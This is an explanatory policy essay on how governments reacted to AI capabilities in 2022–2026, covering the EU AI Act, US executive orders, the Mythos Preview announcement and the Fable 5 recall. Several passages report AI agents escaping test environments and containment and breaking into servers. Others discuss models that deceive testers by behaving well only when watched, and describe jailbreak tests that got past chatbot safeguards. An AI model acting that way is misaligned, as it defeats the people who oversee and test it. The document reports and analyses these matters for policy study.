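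The Act's other main part sets duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets public services. These duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images of real people, and the ban took effect in December 2026.

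The part of the Act that legislators added after ChatGPT has therefore kept to its timetable, while the part they designed earlier has slipped. The earlier part would probably have been harder to put into practice whenever its drafting began, because it affects far more organisations. Its high-risk duties reach employers, schools, hospitals and police forces across 27 countries, while the rules for the most powerful models apply to a few developers. A defender of the strong form of the premise could still cite the delay as evidence that rules drafted for a technology nobody has yet seen tend to fit it badly.

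South Korea has moved more quickly from a general law to detailed rules. Its framework law on AI supports the industry and sets requirements for trustworthy systems. The government issued the law's enforcement decree in January 2026.

### Who in government can judge an AI system?

Passing a law usually takes less time than building an office that can apply it. In 2022, the Pentagon gave an office the job of overseeing the military's responsible use of AI. By February 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, that office had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), which reports findings by the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog that audits federal agencies for Congress.

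Civilian agencies have a similar problem when they buy AI. In April 2026 the GAO reported that agencies struggled to recruit specialists who could evaluate contractors' proposals, had a limited understanding of some costs and did not systematically share what they learned with each other. *THE COST OF STAYING AHEAD* (City Zero, 2026) argues that these look like ordinary administrative failings but leave governments using systems they cannot evaluate independently. Such an agency may depend on the seller to explain what a system can do, and may not notice when the system fails.

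Officials can still change the terms on which the government buys AI. In October 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, issued an AI policy that agencies could put into new contracts immediately, before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A contract clause can impose duties on a supplier quickly, but the government still needs someone who can tell whether the supplier has met them.

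Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare such measures to the shortcuts programmers take to finish software on time, which save work now but make later work harder. They say the government builds up "regulatory debt" when it avoids writing laws for new technologies and relies on ones it wrote for other purposes and industries. In June 2026, for example, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models for nearly three weeks. They want Congress to rework the older rules and create an expert agency. Their comparison is persuasive about government capacity, because staff who spend their time adapting unsuitable powers have less time to learn about AI.

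Some public bodies have shown that useful tests need not take many resources. In November 2026 the GAO reported on a test in which its investigators posed as people planning attacks and asked four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, for help. Each time, it took them under 12 hours to get usable plans for bombing a target and for attacking the power grid. Kornbluh cites this as evidence that the companies' safeguards are failing. The test also shows that an auditor with no special role in AI safety could find a serious weakness in public products. To do the same for an unreleased model, evaluators would need access from its developer.

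### Why did governments act when they did?

All these measures came soon after ChatGPT, but it was not the only reason for them, since several governments already had work under way. China had regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021 and AI-generated fakes in 2022, so its officials had recent rules to build on. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had proposed holding a global summit in London by the end of 2019. The White House had published voluntary principles, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, shortly before ChatGPT came out. As Kingdon's theory predicts, governments moved fast partly because people had prepared proposals in quieter years.

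After ChatGPT became popular, American policymakers turned from harms in how people used AI to risks that might emerge from the models' own capabilities, as Christodorescu and colleagues observe. Earlier work cannot explain this change, since the Blueprint dealt with unfair or opaque decisions by algorithms. The same shift happened in Britain and the EU. A visible system seems to have moved the more speculative concern to the centre of policy within months, after scientists and philosophers had raised it for a decade with little effect on governments.

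Competition with China also shaped policy, but it had begun to do so before ChatGPT. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release. Rivalry explains the export controls and the British talk of becoming an AI "superpower" better than it explains the requirement to report safety tests. But that requirement also had a security purpose, since the government could use the reports to learn which companies were building models that might help an enemy.

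The role of lobbying is harder to judge. One rough measure is industry's share of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. According to Stanford HAI, that share was 28% in the Congress of 2021–22 and 27% in that of 2023–24, then rose to 37% in 2025. Companies sent more people during the surge because there were many more witnesses overall, but their share did not grow until the federal government had begun to turn against regulation. This measure leaves out private lobbying and doesn't show whom the legislators believed.

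The British case shows more clearly what visibility did, because the government changed its mind within about three months. ChatGPT had been public since November, and ministers still thought regulation premature at the end of March. Around then or soon after, OpenAI released GPT-4, thousands of people signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training stronger models, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers, and the heads of the main companies met Sunak. Seeing the chatbot had not been enough to change British policy, but it probably made ministers willing to listen to warnings they would have ignored a year earlier. The people who gave those warnings also suggested a summit. The order of events doesn't fit a simple story in which officials see a system and then act, though one country's experience over a few months isn't enough to separate the causes.

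### Why did some of it come undone?

Biden's order ended mostly because the government changed. Trump had different priorities and could revoke it without asking Congress. Voters gave him little reason to hesitate. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire describes AI as a "total nonfactor" in the 2024 presidential election.

Elections explain less elsewhere. British voters replaced their government with one that had promised stricter rules, but it did not introduce them. Ursula von der Leyen was president of the European Commission both when it proposed the AI Act and when it postponed its duties for high-risk systems. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that British ministers may have feared losing investment, especially from American companies that could easily go elsewhere. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that some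 of these companies outspent the whole British state on innovation and that ministers should approach them with humility. The Chinese officials who relaxed their draft had a similar motive, since they wanted China to lead in AI. Competition thus discouraged governments from restricting their own companies, while encouraging them to limit their rivals' access to technology.

Some measures were also hard to put into practice. Stanford HAI calls Colorado's law a case study in how hard sweeping rules are to carry out. Texas legislators removed most duties on private companies from their own broad bill before passing it in 2025. Legislators in both states wanted to regulate AI, so hostility to regulation cannot fully explain these retreats.

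Officials were paying close attention to AI while they dismantled or delayed some of the rules for it. Congress heard more than five times as many witnesses on AI in 2025 as in 2022, and state legislators introduced nearly twice as many bills in 2025 as in 2024. Loss of interest is therefore the least convincing explanation for these reversals. Attention can be necessary for a burst of new policy but not enough to protect that policy afterwards.

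Estimates of *v*, the readiness a society gains in a year with visible systems, depend on when they are made and for which country. An estimate made in December 2023 would have counted the reporting duty in Biden's order and the expected growth of the American institute. Two years later the duty was gone and the institute had barely grown, so the lasting gain was much smaller. Britain kept more of its new capacity than the United States did, and the EU kept more of its new law.

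### Barnett's case for optimism

In late 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes about the risks and economics of AI, argued that people worried about AI had long assumed humanity would be inattentive, with governments either missing the danger until it was too late or doing little about it. He thought events had shown this to be false, and that society would give AI risk something close to the attention and diligence it deserves. He pointed to Biden's order, the Bletchley summit, the scientists' statement on extinction, the hearings in Congress and the wide press coverage, all of which came while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy.

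Barnett expected the trend to continue because people often think ahead, take advice from informed experts, and naturally care about AI safety when the alternative is death. His argument depended most on gradual progress. He expected capabilities to grow noticeably over years, so that researchers could study failures in real models and regulators could tighten the rules as they learned. His view is an optimistic version of the weak form of the premise, in which society responds to what it can see and will see enough in time.

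He was arguing partly against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2017 that there would be no "fire alarm" for AGI, meaning no event after which everyone knows it is time to act and can say so without embarrassment. ChatGPT was at least a partial alarm. It made AI risk a respectable subject for prime ministers, but it did not create agreement that AGI was near.

In the sharpest reply, Oliver Habryka, who runs a forum for discussing AI risk, said he expected governments never to adopt tests that could cope with a model that deceives its testers. He thought a regulator might run superficial tests, see good results and stop worrying. Barnett answered that if deception proved hard to detect, researchers would build models that demonstrated the problem and regulators would adapt. He gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements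 for uncovering deception in the most powerful models, such as running them in simulations or examining their internal workings.

Others agreed that governments regulate frightening technologies by default but doubted that they do it thoughtfully. Barnett shared that concern and said he worried more about hasty rules than about neglect. His example was a 1998 American copyright law that banned people from breaking digital locks even when they were not infringing any copyright. Some critics think the law discouraged computer security research.

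Barnett has been right about attention. In September 2026 the UN Security Council heard from Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI company Hugging Face. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned that humanity must govern AI "before it governs us" (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*).

His expectation of diligence has proved much less accurate, especially in the country he was mainly writing about. Biden's order, the first evidence he offered, lasted less than fifteen months. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by November his administration had not explained how it would check that they complied, ABC News reported. The companies had already made voluntary safety commitments at a summit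 in Seoul in May 2024, so American policy had returned to pledges more than two years later, after the models had become far stronger.

Colorado's AI law and the EU's duties for high-risk AI give some support to the fear of hasty regulation, because legislators passed wide-ranging rules and then had to delay or narrow them. In American federal policy, a larger problem than haste has been that a small centre without a leader does the testing, and companies take part only if they choose to.

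McGuire makes a prediction like Barnett's, but for a different reason. He expects AI to be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election because disruption to jobs and security will by then affect voters personally. Barnett's reasoning relied more on foresight and expert advice. In 2025 the American government loosened the rules despite plenty of expert warnings and highly visible AI, when few voters had yet lost anything because of AI. So far, that fits McGuire's explanation better, though the election is still two years away.

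Barnett's prediction may still come true, later than expected, as a result of the midterm elections. Kornbluh lists proposals that members of Congress had put forward by the end of November 2026. Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders proposed banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring the largest developers to keep a working off switch for their most powerful models. Mark Kelly proposed giving technical and security agencies six months to define levels of hazard, including for loss of control, and the safeguards each level requires.

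A bill from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy comes closest to Barnett's forecast about deception. It would have testers assigned by the government check models before their release or wide internal use. To answer Habryka, the testers would have to catch a model that behaves well only while they are watching. Training and paying people with that skill would cost much more than the $10 million a year that Congress now gives its testing centre.

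## Must a system be released before governments act on it?

Governments can respond to a system before the public can use it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it did not release to the public, and within ten days the model dominated a meeting of the world's finance ministers. Most governments responded to ChatGPT only after it had tens of millions of users, and OpenAI's case for iterative deployment depends partly on the idea that release is what prompts governments to respond.

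### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

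Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools, which Anthropic expected attackers to have soon.

AI companies benefit from describing their products as powerful, so an outside test is better evidence than a company's announcement. Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, had access to Claude Mythos Preview and published its results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, which involve breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. No model had completed an exercise at that level before April 2025. The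 institute had also built a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. But the institute could measure how much AI had improved, because it had tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023 and made its tests harder as the models got better. A government that began testing in April 2026 would have had no earlier results for comparison.

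### The first reactions

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury. They wanted the banks to take precautions against Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television.

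The spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank took place the following week. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reports that most policymakers had expected to discuss the conflict in the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but many wanted to talk only about AI and the banking system. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called the model a very serious challenge. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said she did not think any existing governance framework could deal with it.

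Most of the European regulators there had not been able to test the model. They had a detailed public account, some flaws that software maintainers had already confirmed and patched, and reports from American banks that were using it. This evidence was enough to change the agenda of an international meeting, but it did not convince everyone. Milliken reported in *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* that some cybersecurity experts later called the fears of unfettered hacking overstated.

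Officials drew on some preparations that had nothing to do with AI and so didn't require seeing the system in question. François-Louis Michaud, the head of the European Banking Authority, said his agency was "not starting from scratch". It had been hiring cybersecurity specialists since it gained the power to supervise banks' main IT suppliers, and European regulators had paid more attention to cyberattacks since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

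In a joint statement, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury told firms to repair vulnerabilities faster, check their suppliers and prepare to recover from attacks. The three bodies did not name Mythos, and they said they were reinforcing existing messages, not setting new expectations.

### The executive order

The American government had more of its own policy to reverse, because President Trump had spent his first year back in office dismantling Biden's safety measures. By early May 2026, the White House was considering giving the government a formal role in vetting new models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Hassett compared the idea to drug approval. AEI's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game* reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, backed away from the comparison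 that evening and said the government would empower innovators, "not bureaucracy".

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony with about three hours to go, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned him that morning and passed on a worry in the industry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system.

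On 2 June, Trump signed a version of the order as Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency decides using classified tests of hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners. Government access can therefore begin before even a limited release such as Project Glasswing. Frazier and Rozenshtein had discussed a longer review window, of 90 days, when they wrote about the leaked draft.

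The rest of the order dealt mainly with defences. Trump told agencies to secure their own networks and set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. He also told them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. He ruled out using the section on new models to create a mandatory licence.

The order was a modest response to a model that had alarmed central bankers. A developer can decline to take part, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The order came with no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically asked Congress to fund the clearinghouse it was supposed to lead.

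### The recall of Fable 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public and had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model without a licence. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had received no specific details of the security concern in writing. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

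Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate trigger seems to have been a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration said that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns.

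Anthropic tested the technique and disputed how dangerous it was. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also led to more refusals of harmless requests.

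On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that he lifted the remaining controls on 30 June and confirmed the decision publicly. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. Officials therefore intervened before the public had access to GPT-5.6.

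### How closely were these steps tied to Mythos?

The evidence that Mythos prompted government action is strongest for the meeting with the banks, which took place on the day of the announcement. People familiar with the meeting said it was about Mythos. The evidence is also good for the executive order, although its text names no model. Hassett linked the order to Mythos on the record in May, when he called Mythos the first of several models that would need testing and said the government had to build a system for them, according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, wrote that Mythos had partly inspired the earlier draft. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) also traced the draft to concern about systems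 like Mythos.

Some of the work had started before Mythos appeared. A source told Axios for *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) that officials had already been developing a plan for the Pentagon to test AI bought by federal, state and local governments. Many of the ideas under discussion came from Biden's revoked order. The Commerce Department's testing centre already had voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic when it added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May. Mythos probably explains the timing of the administration's actions that spring better than their content, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

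Other companies also helped officials interpret the announcement. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write in *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026) that the administration showed interest in restricting AI risks after major companies with early access warned about threats to critical infrastructure. Those companies had used the model and had their own systems to protect, so they did not have to take Anthropic's word for the danger.

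The export controls are harder to interpret, even though Lutnick named the models in his letter. Froman (2026), in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, lists three possible explanations. The government may have been reacting to the way around the safeguards, reacting to Anthropic's decision to share a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company, or continuing a feud with Anthropic. Earlier that year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* favoured the feud explanation. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

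The controls are therefore weak evidence that officials act on capabilities themselves. They also came three days after Fable 5's general release, so they could support the view that governments wait for release. That view cannot explain the bank meeting or the executive order.

### Acting fast without a plan

On 26 May, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without an orderly process the government would respond to the next AI threat with whatever a White House under pressure could put together quickly. Lutnick sent his letter 17 days later.

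He relied on a power in a 2018 law on emerging technologies that his department had never used, according to an expert quoted by Reuters. The government had previously tried to control the export of model weights, but never the export of a model itself. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that using software remotely did not count as an export (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). A bill in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

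When Kessler testified in July, members of both parties questioned how the department was using its powers, according to S&P Global (2026). Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler replied that such letters did not need sign-off from other departments. He doubted that more regulation would improve national security, and said that companies now knew what the government could do if they ignored the voluntary route. His defence is coherent, but the prospect of government action makes the route less voluntary than the order implies.

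AEI's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* makes the more basic criticism that a government with no shared understanding of risk cannot distinguish a new danger from an old flaw that a stronger model happens to find. Anthropic's tests suggest that the government may have confused the two in June. According to Anthropic, the government's own testing centre later agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong both before and after the change.

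The improvisation also harmed defence, because the shutdown took away a tool that organisations were using to repair their software. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). In mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). A government can evidently act within days on a capability that most people have never seen, but six months after the announcement of Mythos, American companies still had no public rules to follow.

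### Ways to show a capability without releasing it

If officials only need to see a capability, a developer has several ways to show it to them, and each reaches a different audience.

A published evaluation is open to anyone and lets readers compare a model with earlier ones. But people who cannot interpret it learn little from it, and its tests go out of date. The AI Security Institute expects exercises without defenders to become too easy to distinguish the best models from one another, so it plans to build simulated networks with active monitoring.

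A private briefing or demonstration is faster and can include details that would help attackers if made public. It also favours whoever is invited. At the Treasury meeting, officials privately briefed the chief executives of five banks. Smaller banks, which run much of the same software, learned about the danger later. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* (2026) treats the meeting as a procedural problem that needs rules.

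Staged access teaches people the most, since they can try the model on their own systems. The problem in 2026 was that access spread slowly. British banks still could not use Mythos on 29 May, more than seven weeks after the announcement. Bailey said that Anthropic was willing to share it but that this had been "somewhat caught up" in dealings with the American administration. By October, security teams could apply to an Anthropic programme with three levels of access.

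Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that limiting access concentrates control over AI in a few companies, and that governments and industry leaders put resources into restrictions while underfunding measures that would help society withstand attacks. Project Glasswing partly addresses the second criticism, because its purpose was to get flaws repaired. A harder point to answer, from Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos*, is that Anthropic chose to hold the model back and nothing obliges the next developer to do the same.

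Companies can also disclose incidents. By late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center* (2026). An agent that has broken into another company's servers is harder to dismiss than a test score. But this evidence arrives only after something has gone wrong, and only if someone notices and reports it. The AI Security Institute's announcement also shows that outside testing adds risk, because each evaluator with a dangerous model is another place it can escape from.

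These methods can quickly improve governance capacity and practical defences, but they give most citizens no experience of the system. Public understanding depends on news reports unless people can use the model or something like it.

### Does sharing information speed up development?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that people should publish more about what AI systems can and cannot do. The center's evaluation team was then testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Christiano was thinking mainly of language model agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. He wanted researchers to share their test tasks, the results, and their observations about where the agents did well or badly.

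He thought this would reduce risk because developers who underestimate their own systems are likely to take too few precautions. Shared evidence would also help people agree on how large the danger is and what to do about it. Without it, a regulator and a company can argue for years about a capability that one careful test would confirm or rule out.

One objection is that publishing such information speeds up development. Impressive results attract investors, a public test gives competitors a target, and a company that learns of a rival's success knows the attempt is worth making. Christiano accepted that publication might increase investment in language models and agents. He still thought it worthwhile, partly because he considered language model agents a relatively safe way to build powerful AI, since they do much of their reasoning in text that people can read. He also worried that if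 developers neglected agents for now, they could make rapid progress later as they caught up. OpenAI has the same concern about a compute overhang.

Someone who doubts that readable reasoning will last, or who thinks every month before superintelligence is valuable, should give the objection more weight than he did. The Mythos case offers only a little evidence. In early May, about a month after Mythos was announced, Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched its capabilities. OpenAI must have been far along with GPT-5.5 by April, so the announcement can hardly have prompted its development. We don't know whether the announcement led other companies to put more effort into their models' hacking skills.

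The objection also applies more to training methods than to capabilities. Regulators can learn a lot from a statement that a model can take over a poorly defended network, while competitors learn mostly that it is possible. A description of the training method would help competitors a great deal but be of little use to regulators. Developers can usually report what a model can do without publishing how they trained it, and they can show sensitive evidence to evaluators who agree to keep it secret.

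### How long is the adaptation buffer?

Early information is useful only if society has time to act on it. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, called this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The buffer starts when a capability first appears in one of the most advanced models and ends when it is widely available. The first company to develop the capability spends heavily on computing power. Better chips and methods then make it cheaper to reproduce, until many developers can do so. Some publish their model's weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run the model.

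Toner argued that governments could not stop this spread for long without intrusive controls on computing. She thought they should instead use the time before it happens to strengthen defences. For hacking, that means finding and patching flaws while only a few responsible organisations have the best tools. Anthropic tried to do this with Project Glasswing.

Estimates of the buffer's length in 2026 vary. Logan Graham, who leads safety testing at Anthropic, expected other leading companies to reach a similar capability in six to 18 months, according to The Washington Times (2026). If Axios was right about GPT-5.5, the first company took about one month. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best models with downloadable weights trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If that lag held for Mythos Preview, anyone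 could have downloaded a comparable model by early November. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores and calculated a lag of only about three months.

Epoch AI measured the lag in hacking, while Raschka measured it in overall ability and counted only closed models that the public could use. Epoch AI's figure is therefore more relevant to a warning about cyberattacks. By that figure, British banks without access on 29 May had already lost about a quarter of the buffer.

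Six months is short for the work involved. Anthropic wrote in April that defending the world's software might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months. A bank that already has trained staff and a system for installing patches quickly can use the time well, but one that has to hire the staff first may not finish the work before the six months end.

Secrecy also shortens the usable part of the buffer. Suppose that open-weight developers will match a capability nine months after it first exists, whatever its inventor does. Defenders have nine months to prepare if the inventor announces the capability at once, but only three if the inventor keeps it secret for six. In the second case, an outsider comparing only public models would measure a three-month lag and might conclude that rivals were catching up, when the leader was actually withholding its best work.

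### Capabilities that stay inside the companies

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The models had been difficult to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

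Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases. Officials can do little with either response. The article makes it widely known that stronger models exist, but their capabilities are not visible in the way Mythos Preview's were in April. It does not demonstrate what the models can do, so a hospital, for example, cannot patch its software against them.

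Internal models also matter because companies use them to build the next ones. On 5 November METR, an independent organisation that grew out of Christiano's evaluation team, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

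Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. This is the same objection made to Christiano's argument. It has some force, since evidence of how AI speeds up research may well show competitors how to do the same. But readers of the assessment have to trust METR's conclusion without being able to check the best evidence for it. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Nobody outside Anthropic could have corrected the company's account without seeing internal data.

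An arrangement like this lets a handful of evaluators see a capability, if the company permits it. Governments could demand the same access by law and keep the details confidential. Under Executive Order 14409, the US government can only ask for access. The order's 30-day window applies to models that a developer plans to share with others, so a model the developer never intends to share has no release date from which to count the 30 days.

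European regulators may soon test how far their law reaches. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, over escapes from test environments that both companies had disclosed. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

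An investigation that begins with a company's own disclosure could make other companies less willing to disclose. The EU's AI Act reduces that risk by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, so failing to report can also be an offence. A larger obstacle is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that this puts companies' internal tests outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, regulators could not use the Act against a developer whose unreleased model broke into someone else's computers during a test.

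## What has been prepared before there was anything to see?

After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, governments drew on five earlier pieces of policy: principles from the OECD, a risk framework ordered by the US Congress, American controls on chip exports, two sets of Chinese rules, and a draft EU law. These count against the strong form of the premise, which implies that governments would have made almost nothing before then that could later be used for advanced AI. But most of the five began as responses to earlier technology that people could already see, so they are weaker evidence against the strong form than they first appear.

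### Principles and a risk framework

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, held its first forum on AI in 2016, the year Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. An expert group began drafting principles in 2018, and 42 countries adopted them in May 2019. Under the principles, AI should be fair, transparent, safe and accountable. The OECD's stated reason for them was the need for a stable international policy environment that would help people trust and adopt AI, rather than any particular accident or product.

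The OECD's general principles don't bind companies, but they gave governments a shared vocabulary. Britain, Israel and Japan drew on them in their own policies, according to the OECD (2024), and the EU's AI Act uses the OECD's definition of an AI system. The G7's October 2023 code of conduct for advanced AI also builds on the principles, as Christodorescu and colleagues note. The 2019 definition covered systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. In 2023 the OECD added "content" to cover generative AI, which took far less work than writing a new definition.

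In a law that took effect on 1 January 2021, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) two years to write the risk framework, which is voluntary guidance on managing AI's risks. Legislators wanted American AI to be competitive and trustworthy, and by then they had seen AI fail in use. NIST had reported in 2019 that many facial recognition programs produced more false matches for Asian and Black faces than for white ones.

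NIST published two drafts of its AI Risk Management Framework before ChatGPT appeared and the final version eight weeks afterwards, so very little of it can have been a response to chatbots. It sets out how organisations should assign responsibility for AI, map where a system could do harm, and measure and manage the risk. These steps apply to almost any technology. In July 2024 NIST added a companion document on twelve risks of generative AI. Legislators in Colorado and Texas wrote laws that offered a legal defence to companies following the framework, and Biden's government set up its centre for testing AI models inside NIST.

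### Controls on chips

The American chip controls came closest to being based on foresight alone. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It cited surveillance and military uses, including the design of weapons of mass destruction. Some of that surveillance was already visible, but no AI system had yet given China the military advantage that American officials feared.

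Officials also had precedents and proposals to draw on. The first Trump administration tightened restrictions on Chinese companies, most notably Huawei, between 2018 and 2020. In 2021, a commission created by Congress warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and discussed export controls, as Ritchie and colleagues recount.

The technical limits in the new rules worked for about a month. In November 2022 the chipmaker Nvidia announced a version of its leading AI chip for the Chinese market, with connections just slow enough to stay within the limits. The government took until October 2023 to close this loophole. The legal powers and the experience of using them lasted much longer, and in June 2026 the same department applied export law to Anthropic's models.

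### China's rules for feeds and fakes

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, worked backwards from the text of China's first AI rules to find the origin of each provision. His *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) shows that nearly every one began with something people could see. The rules on recommendation algorithms go back to the Communist Party's alarm in 2017 over Toutiao, a popular news app whose software chose the stories each reader saw. In 2020 a magazine article described how delivery companies' algorithms pushed couriers into danger, and the public outcry led regulators to add protections for workers within a year. The rules on synthetic media began with online face-swap videos.

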